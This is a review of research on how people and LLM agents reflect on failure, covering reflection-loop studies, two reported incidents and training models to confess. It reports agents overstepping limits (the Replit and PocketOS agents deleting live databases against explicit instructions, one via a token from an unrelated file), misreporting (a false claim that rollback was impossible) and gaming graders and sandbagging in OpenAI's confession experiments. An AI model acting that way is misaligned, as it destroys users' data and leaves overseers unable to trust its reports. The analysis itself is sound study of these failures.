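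Judging how often something happens takes more thought than reading a sentence, which could have slowed the comparison group. *Patients with schizophrenia activate behavioural intentions facilitated by counterfactual reasoning* (2017) used a version in which participants only had to read in both cases. An event such as "I have missed the train" appeared on a screen, followed two seconds later by either "I should have" or a neutral phrase such as "It has five words". The counterfactual cue still made the matching intention easier to activate, including for the patients.

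In one of Smallman's five experiments, a counterfactual about one specific behaviour helped people form an intention about a different but relevant one. Shared wording is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that "I could have been more careful" speeds up people's answers to "I will be more careful".

In Smallman's other experiments, counterfactuals about a specific behaviour helped people form intentions more than counterfactuals about a broad category of behaviour or a personality trait. After a failed exam, for example, thinking "I should have read the textbook" should help more than thinking "I should have been more diligent".

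A specific act is easier to turn into an intention than a whole approach, whether or not the act was the real problem, and this may make deep errors harder to correct. Smallman also cites research showing that failure leads people to describe in more detail how they acted and to say less about why. Both tendencies would help someone who had made a slip, but not someone who had pursued the wrong aim.

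### Anagrams and near accidents

Reaction times are weak evidence of what people go on to do. Roese's experiments, published in 1994, measured intentions and performance. In one, students recalled a disappointing exam and imagined either a better result (an upward counterfactual) or a worse one (a downward counterfactual). Those who imagined a better result reported stronger intentions to do things that would help them succeed. In another, students solved anagrams on a computer, produced counterfactuals and then solved more anagrams. They improved more when asked for upward counterfactuals than for downward ones, and more when they imagined adding something to the past than removing something from it. The instructions had no significant effect on mood in the anagram experiment, so it offers little support for the idea that people improved because they felt bad.

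In *Counterfactual thinking, persistence, and performance*, Markman, McMullen and Elizaga (2008) tried to separate the two routes. They gave 80 students ten anagrams, each with several solutions and no time limit. The computer then displayed the same feedback to every student, that they had found exactly half of the possible solutions, regardless of how many they had found. Some students wrote about how they could have done better, and others about how they could have done worse. They then spent a minute either vividly picturing that imagined result or comparing it with their real one, before starting a second set of ten anagrams.

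| What the students thought about | Average time on the second set | Average solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| A better result, compared with the real one | 15.1 minutes | 16.4 |
| A better result, pictured by itself | 10.7 minutes | 12.1 |
| A worse result, compared with the real one | 8.2 minutes | 11.6 |
| A worse result, pictured by itself | 12.0 minutes | 14.6 |

The students who compared their result with a better one and those who pictured a worse one were in the lowest moods, but they worked longest and found the most solutions. This fits the content-neutral route. It also means a downward counterfactual can be useful if it worries people instead of comforting them.

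But bad moods and extra time did not explain all of the benefit of comparing the real result with a better one. Students who made this comparison also came up with more usable strategies, such as looking for common letter combinations. Students with more useful strategies found more solutions, even after Markman and colleagues controlled for mood and time. One student who was just picturing success instead imagined the letters forming words by themselves. Much like the restatements that Stragà and colleagues set aside, this describes success without anything that would bring it about.

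The experiment is good evidence that the kind of counterfactual matters, but weaker evidence that counterfactual thinking itself does, because every group did some. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the moods or strategies, so their account of the two routes relies on correlations, and the correlation between strategies and solutions was borderline. Anagrams are also an unusually favourable task for the theory, because with no time limit almost anyone who keeps trying will find more words, which makes "I should have tried harder" nearly always good advice.

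Morris and Moore (2000) analysed reports that experienced pilots had filed after dangerous incidents. The pilots often described both how things could have been worse and how they could have been better. Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) report in *Choosing remedies after accidents* that only the thoughts about a better outcome enabled the pilots to learn. More precisely, pilots drew lessons when they thought about how they themselves could have reduced the danger.

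Pilots who were accountable to superiors in an organization had fewer of these self-critical thoughts and learned less. Morris and Moore found the same pattern among college students who operated a flight simulator under different conditions of accountability. These results are a reason to be careful with accounts written for a boss. However, the pilots' counterfactuals and lessons came from the same reports, and a pilot who writes a thorough report is likely to include both. Writing down a lesson also doesn't mean that a pilot will fly more safely.

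### When "if only" gets in the way

Counterfactuals can also serve as excuses. People sometimes put an obstacle in their own way before a test, for example by not practising, so that they can blame it if they fail. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. *Self-Handicapping, Excuse Making, and Counterfactual Thinking* (McCrea, 2008) found that thoughts such as "If I had practised, I would have done well" can protect people's self-esteem and reduce their motivation to improve. Someone who believes this can stay confident about their ability without ever practising. The thought can have this effect even though it looks ideal according to the functional theory, since it describes a better outcome and something the person can change.

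In *If only I could stop generating counterfactual thoughts*, Petrocelli, Seta and colleagues (2012) looked for a similar effect on studying. In their first study, 41 psychology students took a practice exam of 16 questions from the ACT, a US college entrance test, with four questions each in English, mathematics, reading and science. The computer then went through the exam one question at a time, explaining why each answer was right or wrong and asking for the student's first thought. Next, the students had to spend at least five minutes with study materials and could continue for as long as they liked before taking a final exam of equal difficulty.

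Students wrote a counterfactual after about a third of their wrong answers. One wrote, "Shoulda read the question more carefully." Between the two exams, their scores rose in topics where they had written no counterfactuals but not in topics where they had written at least one, even though scores in both groups of topics started at about the same level.

The large difference in study time is hard to interpret. Beyond the required five minutes, students spent an average of 38 seconds on topics with a counterfactual and 117 seconds on topics without one. These are totals, and most topics had no counterfactual, because the average student wrote only 1.4 counterfactuals across all four topics. A student who gave every topic equal time could easily show a gap in the same direction. The researchers also point out that students may produce more counterfactuals about topics they are bad at and dislike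 studying those topics.

Their second study addressed that objection by using random assignment. After each wrong answer, about half of the 57 students had to write how they might have answered correctly, while the others wrote whatever came to mind. The first group then studied for 136 seconds beyond the minimum, and the second for 183. Only the second group improved significantly on the final exam.

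The students' ratings of their own skill suggest a reason. Among students who did relatively poorly on the practice exam, those who had to write counterfactuals rated themselves as more skilled than the others did. Students who rated themselves as more skilled also studied less. Petrocelli and colleagues connect this with Metcalfe's finding that people spend less time on material once they believe they have learned it.

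This experiment gives fairly credible evidence that writing counterfactuals lowered students' scores, but weaker evidence that it did so by reducing study time. Including the compulsory five minutes, the counterfactual group studied only about a tenth less, yet the difference in final scores was large. Writing "I could have got this right if..." after every mistake might also have distracted students from the explanation of the correct answer, which was available at the same time.

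The Monty Hall problem shows how even a true counterfactual can mislead. A prize is hidden behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one from the other two. The player can then stay with the first door or switch to the remaining one. The first choice is right one time in three, so staying wins a third of games and switching wins two thirds.

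After any loss in the Monty Hall problem, a player can truthfully say that the other decision would have won. Over 30 games, someone who always switches will lose about 10 and could think "if only I had stayed" after each, while someone who always stays will lose about 20 and could think "if only I had switched". A player who kept an accurate count of both would learn to switch. But people tend to imagine undoing actions more readily than failures to act, and switching feels more like an action. If losing after a switch prompts more regret, a player could end up with the worse strategy even though each of these thoughts was true. Petrocelli and Harris reported in 2011 that counterfactuals inhibit learning in this problem, and they attributed this to the bad advice that players drew from them.

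### Does it help to name the right cause?

Petrocelli and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. A counterfactual may help only if it identifies the right cause and the person is both able and motivated to act on it. They suspect that students in Roese's anagram experiment mostly wished they had persisted or concentrated more, which would have helped. On an exam, a wrong answer can have causes other than a lack of time or focus, and thinking "if only I'd spent more time on the question" can make a lack of knowledge look like a small lapse.

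Suppose a physics question asks for a car's acceleration and a student gives its speed. After seeing the correct answer, the student thinks "I would have got it right if I hadn't misread the question". If that is true, the student can read more slowly next time and doesn't need to study. But if the student doesn't know the difference between speed and acceleration, reading more slowly won't help, and a student who believes the counterfactual will see no reason to study.

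Having just seen the answer, the student is also in a bad position to judge. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Petrocelli and colleagues cite evidence that counterfactuals can strengthen this bias, although they can sometimes reduce it. The student would therefore learn little from rereading the question. A new question about acceleration would be a better test, because a student who had only misread the first one should be able to answer it.

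This explanation is plausible, but Petrocelli and colleagues arrived at it after seeing their results. They counted counterfactuals without scoring whether each one was correct, so they could not check whether the correct ones helped. An earlier study by Nasco and Marsh also complicates the explanation. Students listed counterfactuals after receiving a real exam grade. The day before their next exam, they recalled those thoughts and reported any changes they had made. Students who had listed more upward counterfactuals did better on the next exam, apparently because they had made changes and felt more in control.

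Petrocelli and colleagues think that asking students to recall the counterfactuals may have reminded them of what they had meant to do. If they are right, the two studies' results might differ because of the reminder and not because one group had found better causes. Someone who correctly diagnoses a failure but forgets the diagnosis before the next attempt won't benefit much from it.

Morris and colleagues came closer to a direct test, because they varied which event people imagined changing. Their participants read about a factory that had started to build a new lawn mower on an old assembly line. The mowers no longer arrived steadily, so workers had begun reaching up the line to start on the next one early. One worker, Paul, lost his balance while reaching and caused a mower to fall on some delicate instruments.

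In a pilot study, 54 students rated the effectiveness of two remedies on a seven-point scale. Changing the workers, by retraining or replacing them, averaged 3.3, and changing the work environment averaged 5.5. Only 13 percent rated changing the workers more highly. The researchers then asked 58 management students to complete an "If only" sentence before choosing a remedy. Nearly half imagined that Paul had not reached up the line, and 56 percent of these students then recommended a remedy aimed at the workers, compared with 13 percent of those who had imagined a better assembly line.

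People who already blamed the workers might have given both answers for that reason. To rule this out, the researchers gave another 62 students either the beginning of the "if only" sentence or no sentence. Of those given "If only the worker...", 24 percent preferred retraining to redesigning the line, compared with 9 percent of those given "If only the assembly line..." and 12 percent of those given no sentence. In an experiment that reversed the order, students who thought about a remedy first did not change their "if only" thoughts to match it.

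The focus of a counterfactual seems to influence what people decide to fix. It is less certain that thinking about the worker made anyone choose a worse remedy than they would have without a prompt. The groups had only about 20 students each, and the difference was statistically significant only between the two groups that completed a sentence. Even after thinking about the worker, most students did not prefer retraining. Because the factory is fictional, the evidence that retraining is the worse remedy is the opinion of other students.

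The case also shows that a counterfactual can meet the proposed conditions and still not apply the next time. "If only Paul had not reached up the line" is true, and Paul could have acted on it, but other workers will also be tempted to reach when the line is uneven. Likewise, a player who switched doors and lost would have won by staying, but only by luck.

### Guided reviews

If people often settle on the wrong alternative by themselves, more structured reflection might help. In an after-event review, or debrief or after-action review, people go over what they were trying to do, what happened, why it happened and what they should do next time. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 percent on average compared with control groups. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur found a somewhat larger average effect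 of about 0.8 standard deviations.

These results are much more encouraging than those from the ACT experiments, but they don't isolate the effect of counterfactuals. A debrief usually combines reflection with feedback, discussion and setting goals, and any of these could produce the improvement. Debriefs can also cover successes, and Ellis and Davidi (2005) found that soldiers in navigation training improved more when they reviewed their successes as well as their failures than when they reviewed only their failures. A success gives people something to compare a failure with. If they did the same thing both times, it is less likely to have caused the failure.

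The order of the questions may also matter. People completing an "If only" sentence can go straight to the last thing that went wrong. Starting a review with what they were trying to do gives them a chance to notice that they misunderstood the task before they blame a particular action.

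## What agents write after failing: evidence from logs

A reflection loop saves the accounts that an agent writes after failing, so researchers can read them without questioning the agent. In some accounts, the agent finds nothing wrong. In others, it restates the symptom, blames the wrong step or misunderstands the task. The evidence comes from models released before mid-2025, in several cases GPT-3.5, so newer agents may make these mistakes less often.

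The wording of the request affects what an agent writes, as it does for people. In the code they released for Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues ask the AlfWorld agent for a new plan "with reference to specific actions that you should have taken". This resembles the instruction in the height-puzzle experiment that led people to name things they could control. It also steers the agent towards single actions, so if the logs contain few alternatives about the goal or how the agent interpreted the task, the prompt may be partly responsible. The agent also sees up to three of its earlier plans when it writes a new one, which makes them easy to copy.

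### Finding nothing wrong

In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) gave 60 problems to each of two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The problems included olympiad mathematics, household plans and questions about financial tables. After every three steps, the model had to go through a five-point checklist about the state of its work, its consistency, its assumptions, its direction and its next step. These checks differ slightly from Reflexion's reflections because nobody had told the model that it had failed.

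Huang audited 100 of Qwen's checks and judged 90 of them formulaic. In a typical one, Qwen wrote that it had found no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and would continue. Only 8 raised a real problem or led to a change of course. Reflection changed Qwen's answer on 1 problem out of 60, from one wrong answer to another, and Llama's on none. Llama wrote no proper check in 85 percent of its runs, so its answers never changed mostly because it didn't follow the format.

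Writing "No issues" is correct when there are none, but Qwen got all ten financial questions wrong, and all ten of its audited checks were formulaic. In a wider test of 24 ways to make the two models verify answers, they accepted at least 76 percent of the wrong answers.

Huang's structural measures show a contradiction in 52 percent of Qwen's runs with the checklist, compared with 10 percent for a similar agent without it. The formulaic check contains the words "No contradictions with earlier steps", so a keyword count could wrongly include it as a contradiction the agent had found.

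### Restating the symptom

An agent that knows it has failed can no longer report that all is well, but it can describe the failure without explaining it. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for such reflections in run logs that Shinn and colleagues had published. In the AlfWorld logs, GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks. For each task that needed at least one reflection, Dixit and colleagues calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate:

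repetition rate = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections − 1)

Dixit and colleagues call an agent's memory frozen if at least half of its reflections after the first are near copies of earlier ones. If an agent writes five reflections, and the third and fifth nearly copy earlier ones, its memory is frozen because two of the last four are near copies. Two reflections are near copies if a text-matching program scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher.

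The agent needed reflections on 50 tasks, and its memory froze on 16 of them. It took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve those 16, compared with 1.5 for the rest. The rank correlation between repetition and the number of attempts was 0.81, but this is partly a result of how repetition is measured, since an agent that succeeds after one reflection has had no chance to repeat itself. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen tasks may also have been harder.

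The measure compares wording, not meaning, so it can count two reflections as copies when they differ only in which desk they recommend. It also counts a reflection as new if it repeats the same wrong diagnosis in different words.

In WebShop, the agent's memory froze on 55 of 67 tasks. In 121 of the 218 reflections from those runs (56 percent), the agent described what went wrong but not why. "I clicked the wrong item" doesn't help the agent choose another item, because it doesn't specify whether the size, colour or price was wrong. The matching counterfactual, "if I had clicked the right item", is as uninformative as the restatements that Stragà and colleagues set aside.

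The HumanEval logs contain similar cases, even though the tests show which input produced a wrong result. On one problem, the agent had to find a zero of a function by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range being searched. It wrote nine nearly identical reflections about failing to update the lower and upper bounds. None identified the input that caused an endless loop or explained why the range stopped shrinking.

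Still, memory froze on only 4 of 23 HumanEval problems, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to the more detailed feedback. An agent that learns only that it failed has to guess which step caused the failure, and it may choose one that merely sounds plausible.

That makes sense, but their comparison of the benchmarks contains an error. Their table gives average repetition rates of 0.64 for AlfWorld, 0.83 for WebShop, 0.59 for HumanEval and 0.059 for HotPotQA. The text treats these as rates of successful correction, so the WebShop agent appears to have corrected 83 percent of its wrong answers from one attempt to the next, when a high repetition rate means nearly the opposite. Shinn and colleagues had stopped the WebShop runs early because the agent wasn't improving, which fits 83 percent repetition much better than 83 percent correction.

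The HotPotQA figure seems to be a correction rate. The table lists 46 of 100 questions as frozen, which for this benchmark Dixit and colleagues defined as never answered correctly in seven attempts. If each frozen question had a repetition rate of at least 0.5, the average across all 100 could not be below 0.23. So when they claim that the HumanEval agent corrected itself nearly ten times as often as the HotPotQA agent, they appear to be dividing a repetition rate by a correction rate.

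The share of tasks with frozen memory was 17 percent in HumanEval, 32 percent in AlfWorld and 82 percent in WebShop. This pattern fits the feedback explanation, but coding and shopping tasks also differ in many other ways.

### Blaming the wrong step

In some reflections, the agent names the wrong cause. In the AlfWorld run with the mug and the desk lamp, it blamed the order in which it had looked for them, then succeeded using the same order.

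Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, found more harmful cases when they reran Reflexion on HotPotQA and HumanEval with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After an early reasoning error, the agent's reflection often repeated the faulty reasoning, defended it with more faulty reasoning or proposed a superficial edit. In the programming tasks, the agent then repeated the same faulty loops and off-by-one errors. Ozer and colleagues suspect that a model reviewing its own work tends to repeat the reasoning that caused the mistake. They describe these patterns without counting them, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

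Even with a count, a log would be weak evidence that an agent had blamed the wrong step, because it records what the agent did and wrote but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In the desk lamp run, the successful second attempt provides a clue. If a run never succeeds, the log alone doesn't show which alternative would have worked, or whether the agent was capable of any that would, so a reader who calls the reflection wrong is also relying on an untested counterfactual.

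### Getting the task wrong

A reflection that misstates the task is easier to recognise, because the reader can compare it with the instructions. Ozer and colleagues give an example from the HumanEval problem double_the_difference, in which the function should add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote that the function was supposed to "double the difference of the elements in the list", presumably guessing from the name, and rewrote the whole program to do that. An agent's reading of the task is sometimes the best thing for it to reconsider, but here doing so took the agent further from the specification.

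Dixit and colleagues report this kind of error on a much larger scale. They searched the agent's reflections on 16 frozen AlfWorld tasks for the object in each task, such as a mug. None of the 121 reflections mentioned the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation restated the task at the start of every attempt. On some other tasks, the reflections had the right destination but the wrong object. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for mistaking something made up for something observed.

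Their definition of confabulation is too broad because it counts any reflection that doesn't mention the object. "I should have opened the drawer first" would count even if it were true and exactly what the agent needed. But this objection doesn't apply to the tomato, and a score of 0 out of 121 would be remarkable under any reasonable definition.

The paper's own results give better reasons for doubt. The main table lists the attempt on which the original agent solved each of the 16 tasks, and 12 of these are within the first ten attempts. Yet the same column gives a total of zero tasks solved, and Dixit and colleagues write that the agent solved none within ten attempts. The column cannot just be a list of when the runs stopped, because its average is 7.6, the figure they give for how long the agent took to solve these tasks. According to the table, the agent even solved the mug task, on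 attempt 14. That meant putting a mug in the coffee machine, so the agent was probably no longer pursuing a tomato.

One possible explanation is that the tasks got mixed up. The Reflexion code stores an agent's reflections by task number. AlfWorld is built on TextWorld, a framework for text games that can shuffle their order. If the order in the original runs differed from the order in the new analysis, task 22 could have been about a tomato in 2023 and a mug in 2026. The agent would then have remembered its task correctly. This would explain both how it solved the tasks and why it never named the right object.

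This is unproven. The reflections with the right destination are some evidence against it, but AlfWorld tasks share destinations, so a few could match by coincidence. It should be easy to check by comparing each reflection with the task instruction in the same log. Until someone does, the 0 out of 121 is not reliable evidence that agents forget what they were asked to do. The double_the_difference case shows that agents can forget, but not how often they do.

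### Running the tasks without memory

Dixit and colleagues tested whether bad reflections had caused the failures by rerunning the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5 and erasing its memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks in one attempt each, compared with seven and eight attempts in the old logs. They conclude that memory had hurt the agent on those two. The agent failed each of the other 14 tasks ten times in a row, which they take as a sign that those tasks were beyond the model's ability.

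Neither conclusion follows. The old logs list ten of the 14 tasks supposedly beyond the model as solved within ten attempts by an agent using its memory. A Reflexion agent has no reflections to read on its first attempt, so if "in 1 trial" means the first attempt, erasing the memory cannot explain the two quick successes.

Dixit and colleagues do not report a new run of ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5 on the same 16 tasks, which would have been a fairer comparison. Changes since 2023 in the model, the software or the order of the tasks could therefore explain the results.

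### Better reflections and better results

Dixit and colleagues also tried to improve the reflections. In one version, the agent had to quote the step that failed, explain why it failed and write a new plan. In another, a small program searched the failed attempt for commands that got the response "Nothing happens" and for commands that the agent kept repeating. The prompt then listed these failures, and the agent had to explain them without inventing its own interpretation. The table compares these versions with the old logs, the runs without memory and a run of ordinary Reflexion with a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini.

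| Version | Tasks solved within ten attempts, out of 16 | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old GPT-3.5 logs | 12 by the listed attempts, 0 by the stated total | 0% | 0.64 |
| Memory erased | 2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Agent quotes the failed step | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Program lists the failures | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

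The agent repeated itself far less when it received a list of failures. The increase from 0 to 86 percent is less informative, even apart from the possible mix-up, because the new prompt also begins by stating the task. An agent can easily mention a mug when it has just read that its task involved one.

The agent's results improved much less than its reflections. It solved one more task than the agent without memory, which could be luck. That task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Dixit and colleagues report that the agent had kept following a search route for a different room. When the program flagged a command that had done nothing, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded.

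GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two tasks, no more than GPT-3.5 without memory. An agent can therefore remember its task correctly and still not find an alternative that works. GPT-4o-mini also kept repeating itself. On one task, for nine attempts in a row, it wrote its reflections as numbered lists of advice and then entered pieces of the advice as commands. The GPT-4o-mini results may be the most dependable in the paper because they come from new runs, in which the reflections should match the tasks.

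The results on the four HumanEval problems with frozen memory are no more encouraging. The program gave the agent the failing test and the type of error, and all 18 new reflections mentioned the error. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of the problems on its first attempt and wrote no reflections about them. Repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one of the other problems and from 0.50 to 1.00 on the other. The agent solved two of the four problems, the same number as before, and failed one that it had previously solved.

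Ozer and colleagues tried to improve reflections by using more critics. After a failure, several copies of GPT-3.5 with different instructions, such as a sceptic and a strict logician, each diagnose what went wrong. They debate for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their diagnoses into one reflection for the agent. Compared with ordinary Reflexion, accuracy rose from 44 to 47 percent on 100 HotPotQA questions and from 76.4 to 82.6 percent on HumanEval. The HotPotQA gain is only three questions, and on HumanEval the debate version had up to three attempts while ordinary Reflexion seems to have had two. The debate also needed about three times as many model calls.

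Adding more critics cannot help much if the agent never made a mistake. One HotPotQA question asked for a brewery headquartered in Escondido, California. The agent answered "Stone Brewing Co.", and the evaluator marked this wrong because the stored answer was "Stone Brewing". By the fifth attempt, the agent was searching for lists of breweries in Escondido and ran out of actions without giving an answer. The counterfactual "If I had left out 'Co.', my answer would have been accepted" would have been true and easy to act on, but the agent had little reason to think of it because it was told only that its answer was incorrect.

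A second attempt can succeed by luck. To allow for this, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) included a plain retry in *Illusions of reflection*. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

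In half of the 64 sessions, the model had to invent four new questions, and in the other half it had to find four existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected to it. The model then explained its failures and wrote itself advice in three forms: an explanation, a list of keywords and a set of instructions. It tried to replace the failed questions once with each form of advice and once without advice.

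The average share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. It could not have fallen, because questions that had passed the first time still counted. If each failed question had been given another 23 percent chance of passing, the share would have reached about 41 percent (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). This estimate is rough, since some models and sessions did better than others, but it suggests that reflection accounts for little of the increase. The plain retry also did about as well as the keywords and the instructions. Only the explanations seemed to do somewhat better.

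In 85 percent of the cases where a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were so common that about 75 percent would have matched by chance. The observed rate was 89 percent after a plain retry and 84 or 85 percent after each kind of advice, so the advice made the same failure only slightly less likely. On average, the five models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the other three.

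Some of the questions the judges failed may have been valid. When people checked a sample, they agreed only moderately with the judges (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If a judge wrongly failed a question, the model had to explain a fault that did not exist, as the agent with the brewery did.

But some of the repeated mistakes were real. In one session, o4-mini proposed a riddle about the growth of lily pads, reasoning that it was widely shared and not part of the test. In fact, it is one of the test's standard questions. On its second attempt, o4-mini defended the choice and submitted the riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that language models can list the original questions when asked. So o4-mini could probably have acted on the alternative "I should have checked this riddle against the questions already in the test," but it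 didn't come up with it.

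## Accounts agents give of real incidents and of their own rule-breaking

An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task can satisfy an evaluator that checks only the result, so a reflection loop would never require it to consider what else it could have done. These can be the most fundamental errors, because the fault lies in the agent's aim or in how little weight it gave to a limit. People usually learn of them when a user finds damage and demands an explanation, or when researchers test for them. Few accounts from real incidents are public, and two of the best known come mostly from posts by the users who lost data.

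### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. On the ninth day he found that the agent had wiped a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though he had declared a "code and action freeze" and the agent's instruction file included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

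The agent's story changed. According to Hackaday (2025), it first reported that the database appeared empty and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". Lemkin also asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action ..." (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). The agent agreed and listed the instructions it had violated. When Lemkin probed further, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent also said it had seen an empty database and assumed its command would be safe.

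At least one of the Replit agent's statements was false. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback then worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. This error could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would not have tried to recover the data. Hackaday repeated the claim, telling readers that everything was lost. The agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", which Fortune (2025) quotes, also fits poorly with a project in its ninth day, though some of the data may have been older.

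In these reports, the agent talks only about its own conduct. It doesn't mention that an agent doing development work could write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible" and began separating the development and live databases automatically. He also promised a planning-only mode, which suggests that the freeze had been an instruction to the agent and not a technical lock.

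"If I had asked permission, the data would still be there" is probably true, and the agent could act on it. But the instruction file already required the agent to ask, so writing the rule into its memory would only repeat an instruction that had just failed. If the agent really saw an empty database before it ran the command, finding out why it looked empty would have been a more useful alternative. Masad's change would have protected the data whatever the agent did, much as a steadier assembly line would have protected the instruments in the lawn-mower factory.

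### The PocketOS deletion

In the second case, from April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of a small software company named PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when a credential didn't match. The agent looked for a way around the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane's post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (published as lifeof_jer) says the agent then took nine seconds to delete the live database and all volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider.

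Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes the agent's reply when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action without being asked, and not understood what it was doing. This implies that it should have checked, asked, or understood the command before running it. These alternatives all concern the deletion itself. The passage does not mention the agent's earlier decision to use a token from an unrelated file when it could have reported the mismatch and stopped. It also does not mention that the token allowed such a deletion, or that one request could remove the backups along with the database.

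Someone easily disproved the rollback claim by trying a rollback. "Every principle" is too sweeping to check easily or to be much use as a diagnosis. Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors as well as the agent. Some backups may have survived, since Live Science quotes a statement, apparently from the infrastructure provider, that it keeps separate disaster backups.

### How far to trust these confessions

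The two cases show that deployed agents can break an explicit limit and afterwards restate it accurately. In the Replit case, the agent also made a false statement about the damage while admitting to causing it. The cases don't show how often any of this happens, because people rarely publicize minor failures that an agent explained sensibly. The Replit record also consists largely of what Lemkin chose to publish.

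The users' questions helped shape these accounts. Lemkin had already named the act, the missing permission and the freeze in his question, so the agent could sound candid just by agreeing. He also had the agent score its own behaviour, and it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea, and notes that Lemkin also asked for a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. People who fail at a puzzle often name circumstances they could not change, whereas these two agents blamed only themselves, but the questions they were asked hardly encouraged any other answer.

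An apology is also a familiar kind of text. The blog AI Weirdness showed how readily ChatGPT apologises by asking it to revisit its advice to hire a giraffe as chief executive, advice it had never given. Likewise, "I panicked" may repeat what people say after accidents rather than report anything that happened in the model. Checking whether a model's explanation matches what drove its behaviour requires a different kind of test.

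### Training a model to confess

Researchers can remove some of these problems by asking every model the same neutral question after every answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to answer one. After the model's main answer, a system message requests a report with three parts:

1. every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied;
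2. an analysis of whether it satisfied each one;
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate model scores the report only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect confessions to work. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. But even if a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, the model is more likely to be rewarded for pointing to the exact place where it cheated, because that is easy to check. The argument seems weaker when the model could plausibly report that nothing went wrong, because the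 grader would then have to check the whole answer to catch the lie.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess averaged 4.4 percent. It would be easy to read this as an admission rate of 95.6 percent, but as OpenAI defines it, the figure is a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations that went unconfessed is larger:

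unconfessed share = P(violated and did not confess) ÷ P(violated)

If the model had broken instructions in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations. If it had broken them in a fifth, the figure would be 22 percent. (These violation rates are invented for illustration.)

In a separate experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both outputs. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the grader. Its confessions became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all such failures.

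According to the published paraphrase of one confession, the model had "made an attempt" and labelled its sentences, but the counts were wrong. OpenAI treats this as admitting the trick. It reads more like an admission that the counts were wrong, since the excerpt does not state that the labels were meant to mislead the grader.

Barak and colleagues found a clearer gap of this kind when they compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. A judge model sorted each confession into one of five categories, ranging from blaming a failed objective on the bad behaviour to denying that the behaviour had occurred. Training made full admissions more common in most tests. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, in which the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures to confess,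 the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lying, but it seriously limits what confessions can reveal about deep errors. The coding agent that took "most recent" to mean last in the list would write down the right instruction, apply its own reading and report that it had complied. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly about what people ask, but not about what they did not think to ask.

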